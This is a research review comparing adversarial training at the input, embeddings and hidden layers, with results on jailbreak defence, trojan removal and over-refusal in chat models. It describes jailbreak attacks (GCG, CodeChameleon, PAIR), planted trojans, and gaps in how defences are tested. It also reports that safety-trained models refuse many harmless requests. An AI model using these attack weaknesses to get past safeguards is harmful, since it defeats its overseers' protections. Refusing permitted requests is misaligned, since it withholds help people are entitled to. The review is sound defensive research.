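An older experiment found evidence against regularising the hidden layers. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) proposed a method that needs no extra passes through the network. The method stores the sign of the loss gradient at every convolutional block for one batch of images, then adds it to the same block's activations for the next batch. Images paired across consecutive batches mostly belong to different classes, so the stored gradient tends to push an image towards a wrong class.

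At size 0.1, these perturbations cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%, while a one-step attack on the image cut it to 41.6%. But training against them did not make the network correspondingly robust. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after four kinds of training, under one-step attacks of increasing size on the image.

| Training | Clean | Size 0.02 | Size 0.04 | Size 0.06 | Size 0.1 |
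|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| One-step attack on the image | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| One-step attack on the hidden layers | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 69.9 |
| Stored gradients on the hidden layers | 91.2 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

Perturbing the hidden layers gave higher clean accuracy and slightly higher accuracy under the smallest attack. For attacks of size 0.04 and above, perturbing the image gave higher accuracy, and its lead grew to more than seven points at size 0.1.

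Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's analysis of a small two-layer network suggests why. They computed the singular values of its Jacobian, which measure how strongly the network responds to changes in different directions. Training on perturbed images reduced the response in every direction, while training on perturbed hidden layers reduced it only in the weaker ones. The latter left the network sensitive to the differences that help it classify clean images, which an attacker can also use.

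All these tests used single-step attacks. This is a weak check, because a network can learn to resist one-step attacks and still fail when the attacker takes several smaller steps.

The same weakness affects a later method that chooses which layers to penalise. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, measured how far an attack on the image moves each layer's representation φ, relative to that representation's size:

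$$\frac{\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(\hat x)\|_F}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_F}.$$

x is the clean image and x̂ the attacked one. The method identifies the layers where this ratio is unusually high and adds the ratio at those layers to the adversarial training loss. The attack still perturbs the image, but training now penalises the change at the identified hidden layers as well as the error at the output.

Khalooei and colleagues penalised one early layer on CIFAR-10. Under a one-step attack of size 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% on one network and from 47.1% to 48.2% on another. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.8 points. They report improvements of 8.52% and 7.55%, but these are sums over five test conditions, one of them clean images, so the average gains are 1.7 and 1.5 points. An undefended network still classified 43.9% of the images correctly at size 0.03, which suggests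 the attack was mild.

### What the most robust image classifiers do

Gains much larger than AMO's 3 points have come from elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 classifier scores 44.04% and the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scores 75.28%, a difference of about 31 points.

That leading model, MeanSparse, combines the two approaches. Amini and colleagues built it in 2024 from a very large WideResNet that another group had trained on adversarially perturbed images, with many generated images added to the training set. The original network scored 73.71%. They added an operation to its hidden layers that resets a value to its average whenever the two are close, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

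This model was trained with perturbations to the image only, and changing its hidden layers afterwards added 1.6 points. This is modest evidence that changes to the hidden layers can improve a robust network, but not that perturbing those layers during training would help, because nobody tried that on this model.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the attack inside the network. With the network split at one layer into a lower part f and an upper part g, as in Kumari and colleagues' experiment, the training objective is

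$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training on the input has the same form, except that δ is added to x before f. Here δ is added after f, so the lower layers never process it. They still receive gradients, but they learn only to produce representations that the upper layers can handle when those representations are perturbed.

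Kumari and colleagues had combined this objective with attacks on the image. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues used it alone, and for a different purpose. They assumed that an attacker can't reach the hidden layers, but hoped that perturbing those layers would prepare a model for failures its developers had not anticipated, since a hidden state can represent a failure even when nobody has found an input that causes it.

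One of the method's two awkward settings is the layer. Casper and colleagues tried several and kept the one that gave the best clean and robust performance. This was the layer after the last convolutional block in the image network and an early layer in language models (layer 3 of 24 in one model and layer 4 of 32 in another).

The other setting is ε, the limit on the perturbation's size. Hidden units differ in how much they normally vary, so the same limit can be large for one unit and tiny for another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the limit to each unit's normal variation and found no clear difference. They also clipped the perturbed values to the range of the clean activations in the same batch, which keeps the attack from pushing the network far from its normal states. They acknowledge that the perturbation size is hard to interpret and that nobody has a principled way to choose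 it.

A fixed limit also leaves open the rescaling loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed for embeddings. Rescaled limits made no clear difference, which suggests that the loophole didn't matter much in these short fine-tuning runs.

Casper and colleagues ran each method with several values of ε to trace its trade-off between clean and robust performance, since no single value is right. The 68% larger gain on ImageNet is measured by the area under this curve.

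The baseline for that gain was weak, though. Adversarial training on images made most versions of the network less robust to the 18 unfamiliar attacks, although earlier researchers had found that such training can help against the same attacks. No run with random perturbations of the same hidden layer reached the best trade-off curve, so a search for the worst perturbation was necessary, as in Kumari and colleagues' experiment.

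Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make the network give a chosen wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the network on clean data and measured how well each method removed the triggers. Latent training had a 68% larger effect than image training when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but only a 1.5% larger effect when it was a natural object in the scene.

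### A much smaller gain on text

Casper and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training a text classifier with perturbations to either its hidden activations or its input embeddings. The classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to detect descriptions of people being injured. The researchers tested it on misleading examples that people had written to fool earlier classifiers, so neither kind of training included the test attack.

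Latent training improved the trade-off area by only 1.1% more than embedding training. It did better where clean and robust performance were balanced, but not across the whole trade-off curve. The difference was similar for trojan removal, at 1.0%.

The small gap may reflect how close the two perturbation sites are. A perturbation at layer 3 passes through 21 of the model's 24 layers and one at the embeddings passes through all 24, so both methods train nearly the same layers. The latent method also had an advantage because its layer was selected for its results, and the embedding method had no equivalent setting to tune.

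Text generation gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, along with eight trojans. They then fine-tuned it on desirable texts only, with perturbations at the embeddings or at layer 4, and checked how well it had forgotten the rest. They did this with two datasets:

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting trojans |
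|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | no clear difference | latent training better |
| BeaverTails | latent training better | embedding training better |

The trojans were the same in both experiments, so the reversal in the last column came from something other than the triggers. Both kinds of training strengthened the trojans in some runs. Casper and colleagues concluded that latent training usually helps but is less predictable and takes more effort to configure. They did not test jailbreaks.

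All these experiments perturbed one layer at a time, so they test whether an attack works better inside the network than at the input, not whether regularising more layers helps.

### Embeddings against hidden layers in language models

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* has the clearest comparison on larger models. He and colleagues trained three language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared CAT, which perturbs the embeddings, with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a hidden layer. They also tested a version of R2D2 that trains on attacks made of real tokens.

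The table shows how often GCG, which adds optimised tokens to the review, changed the model's answer. The last two columns give accuracy on clean reviews.

| Model | GCG success (%): no defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Clean accuracy (%): CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 97 | 95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 98 | 96 |

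LAT resisted GCG better than CAT did on all three models, by 5 to 25 points, but lost 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. Both methods did well against random tokens, which succeeded in 1% to 4% of attacks on CAT and 0% to 6% on LAT.

The comparison is not controlled, because LAT trained every weight in the model and CAT trained small add-on matrices with less than 1% as many parameters. Such a difference can have a large effect. He and colleagues' own method also perturbs a hidden layer, but it trains only a tiny correction to the hidden representations, with about 0.02% as many parameters as Pythia. GCG succeeded 26% of the time on Pythia with that correction, against 14% with full LAT. This 12-point difference between two latent methods is larger than the 5-point gap between LAT and CAT on the same model.

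The results show that protection against shifted embeddings carries over to changes to real tokens. CAT never trained on changed tokens, yet it did as well as R2D2 on two models and far better on the third, although R2D2 might improve with more training. On Llama, R2D2 needed about 20 times as much computation per step as CAT.

The transfer is incomplete, since GCG attacks still succeeded against CAT's version of Qwen 35% of the time. These attacks also only add tokens to the original review, so they don't test word substitution, where FreeLB did better without its limit on perturbation size.

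### Which tokens and which layers to protect

The correction from He and colleagues works at one layer, which let them test which tokens need protection. On Pythia, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token's representation, and 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens.

They attribute this to attention, which spreads a disturbance between tokens. The last token's next representation is a weighted average over the text, so it picks up any disturbance left in earlier tokens. Suppose the last token gives each of 19 disturbed tokens a weight of 0.04, and all 19 representations have moved by the same vector Δ. Even if the last token's representation is undisturbed, it receives a disturbance of 19 × 0.04Δ = 0.76Δ at the next layer, before the layer's weight matrix rescales it.

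Corrections in an early or middle layer worked much better than corrections near the output, probably because the disturbance had already spread through most of the network by that point. Casper and colleagues also chose early layers for language models, though their best layer for images was near the end.

The evidence from transformers therefore favours regularising a few early or middle layers, across a wide stretch of the text, over treating every layer equally.

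### Jailbreaks, refusals and general ability

Those experiments used a sentiment classifier, so they couldn't test for the main drawback of robust training in chat models, which is that the model starts refusing harmless requests. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced targeted latent adversarial training for chat models. The method searches for perturbations that make a particular harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite them. It perturbs the embeddings and several hidden layers together, so it comes closer than Casper and colleagues' method to regularising the whole network.

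Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared it with later methods on three chat models. They argue that searching for one fixed harmful answer prepares a model for only one kind of failure. Their method learns many perturbation directions at an early layer and measures the average shift each causes at a deeper layer. It collects these shifts as the columns of a matrix C and maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values.

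The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give singular values of 1.41 and 0, so the norm is 1.41. If the shifts are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under all these directions, while a second term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

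The table averages their results over seven jailbreak attacks. The harm score measures how far the answers comply with harmful requests, so lower is better. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused. General ability is the average accuracy on science questions, mathematics problems and a test of common misconceptions.

| Model | Version | Harm score | Over-refusal (%) | General ability (%) |
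|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 29.4 | 5.6 | 79.4 |
| | targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| | target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 15.7 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| | targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4 | 61.9 |
| | target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | original | 50.8 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| | targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
| | target-free LAT | 5.3 | 4.2 | 57.3 |

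Targeted LAT cut harm scores by more than half on every model but made Llama refuse almost four times as many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues' method reduced harm scores further and caused fewer refusals of harmless requests, though it still doubled them on Llama. General ability fell by 0.8 to 4.3 points. Three other methods from 2025 and 2026 (ReFAT, Deep-Refusal and DAT) had harm scores close to targeted LAT's and caused fewer refusals of harmless requests.

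The over-refusal figures may make Chen and colleagues' method look better than it is, because they drew 1,000 of their training prompts from OR-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the over-refusal test. The test prompts were new to the model, though.

In an ablation on Qwen, Chen and colleagues used only the 64 most dissimilar of the 512 directions, and the model was just as robust. Training with a single targeted direction made it less robust, and training without any perturbation left it least robust. The improvement over targeted LAT therefore seems to come from more varied perturbations, and it didn't require perturbing more layers.

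The table omits CAT, so it can't show whether hidden perturbations beat embedding perturbations. The version of targeted LAT it includes may not perturb several layers, because the paper describes the method as adding one vector at one layer.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT, following Sheshadri and colleagues' original procedure, as a baseline for their own defence, which edits a model's activations while it runs. On three of four chat models, LAT reached higher peak safety than their method. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced usefulness more, measured as an average of general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. LAT also had about twice as much training data. This comparison has no embedding-only baseline either.

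The evidence so far suggests that latent adversarial training does not help most against someone who can edit a model's activations, although one might expect it to. In Mishra and colleagues' test, it only slightly reduced the success of activation steering. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama-2-7B model trained with hidden perturbations held up worse than one trained with embedding perturbations against a test built from each model's own internals.

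### How hard the test attacks were

A defence can look strong because the model has learned to resist the attack used in training. Chen and colleagues' results show this when split by attack. On Qwen, targeted LAT lowered the harm score under GCG by 86%, from 49.9 to 6.9. Under CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that uses computer code, it lowered the score by only 15%, from 23.3 to 19.9. Llama and Mistral showed the same pattern, with falls of 14% and 12% under CodeChameleon.

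The later latent methods did little better under CodeChameleon, except for Chen and colleagues' method, which lowered the score to between 6 and 9 on all three models. Some of the directions it learned had made the models answer in a coding style, so its training had covered something similar to this attack. An average over seven attacks hides the other methods' weakness against CodeChameleon, and the next unfamiliar attack might be more like CodeChameleon than GCG.

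An evaluation is also easier to pass if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Assogba and colleagues applied the same twelve transformations to every harmful request, whatever the defence, and only their thirteenth attack, PAIR, adapts to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues used attacks that can adapt, but they don't specify in their main text whether they optimised the GCG prompts again for each defended model. If they reused prompts made for the original model, the harm scores are too low for every defence.

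He and colleagues attacked the finished, defended models, which is a harder test, but one of their results suggests that GCG was not finding the worst case. On Qwen with their low-rank latent defence, GCG succeeded 26% of the time, while random tokens succeeded 38% of the time. GCG therefore missed successful perturbations, and the true worst-case success rate there is at least 38%.
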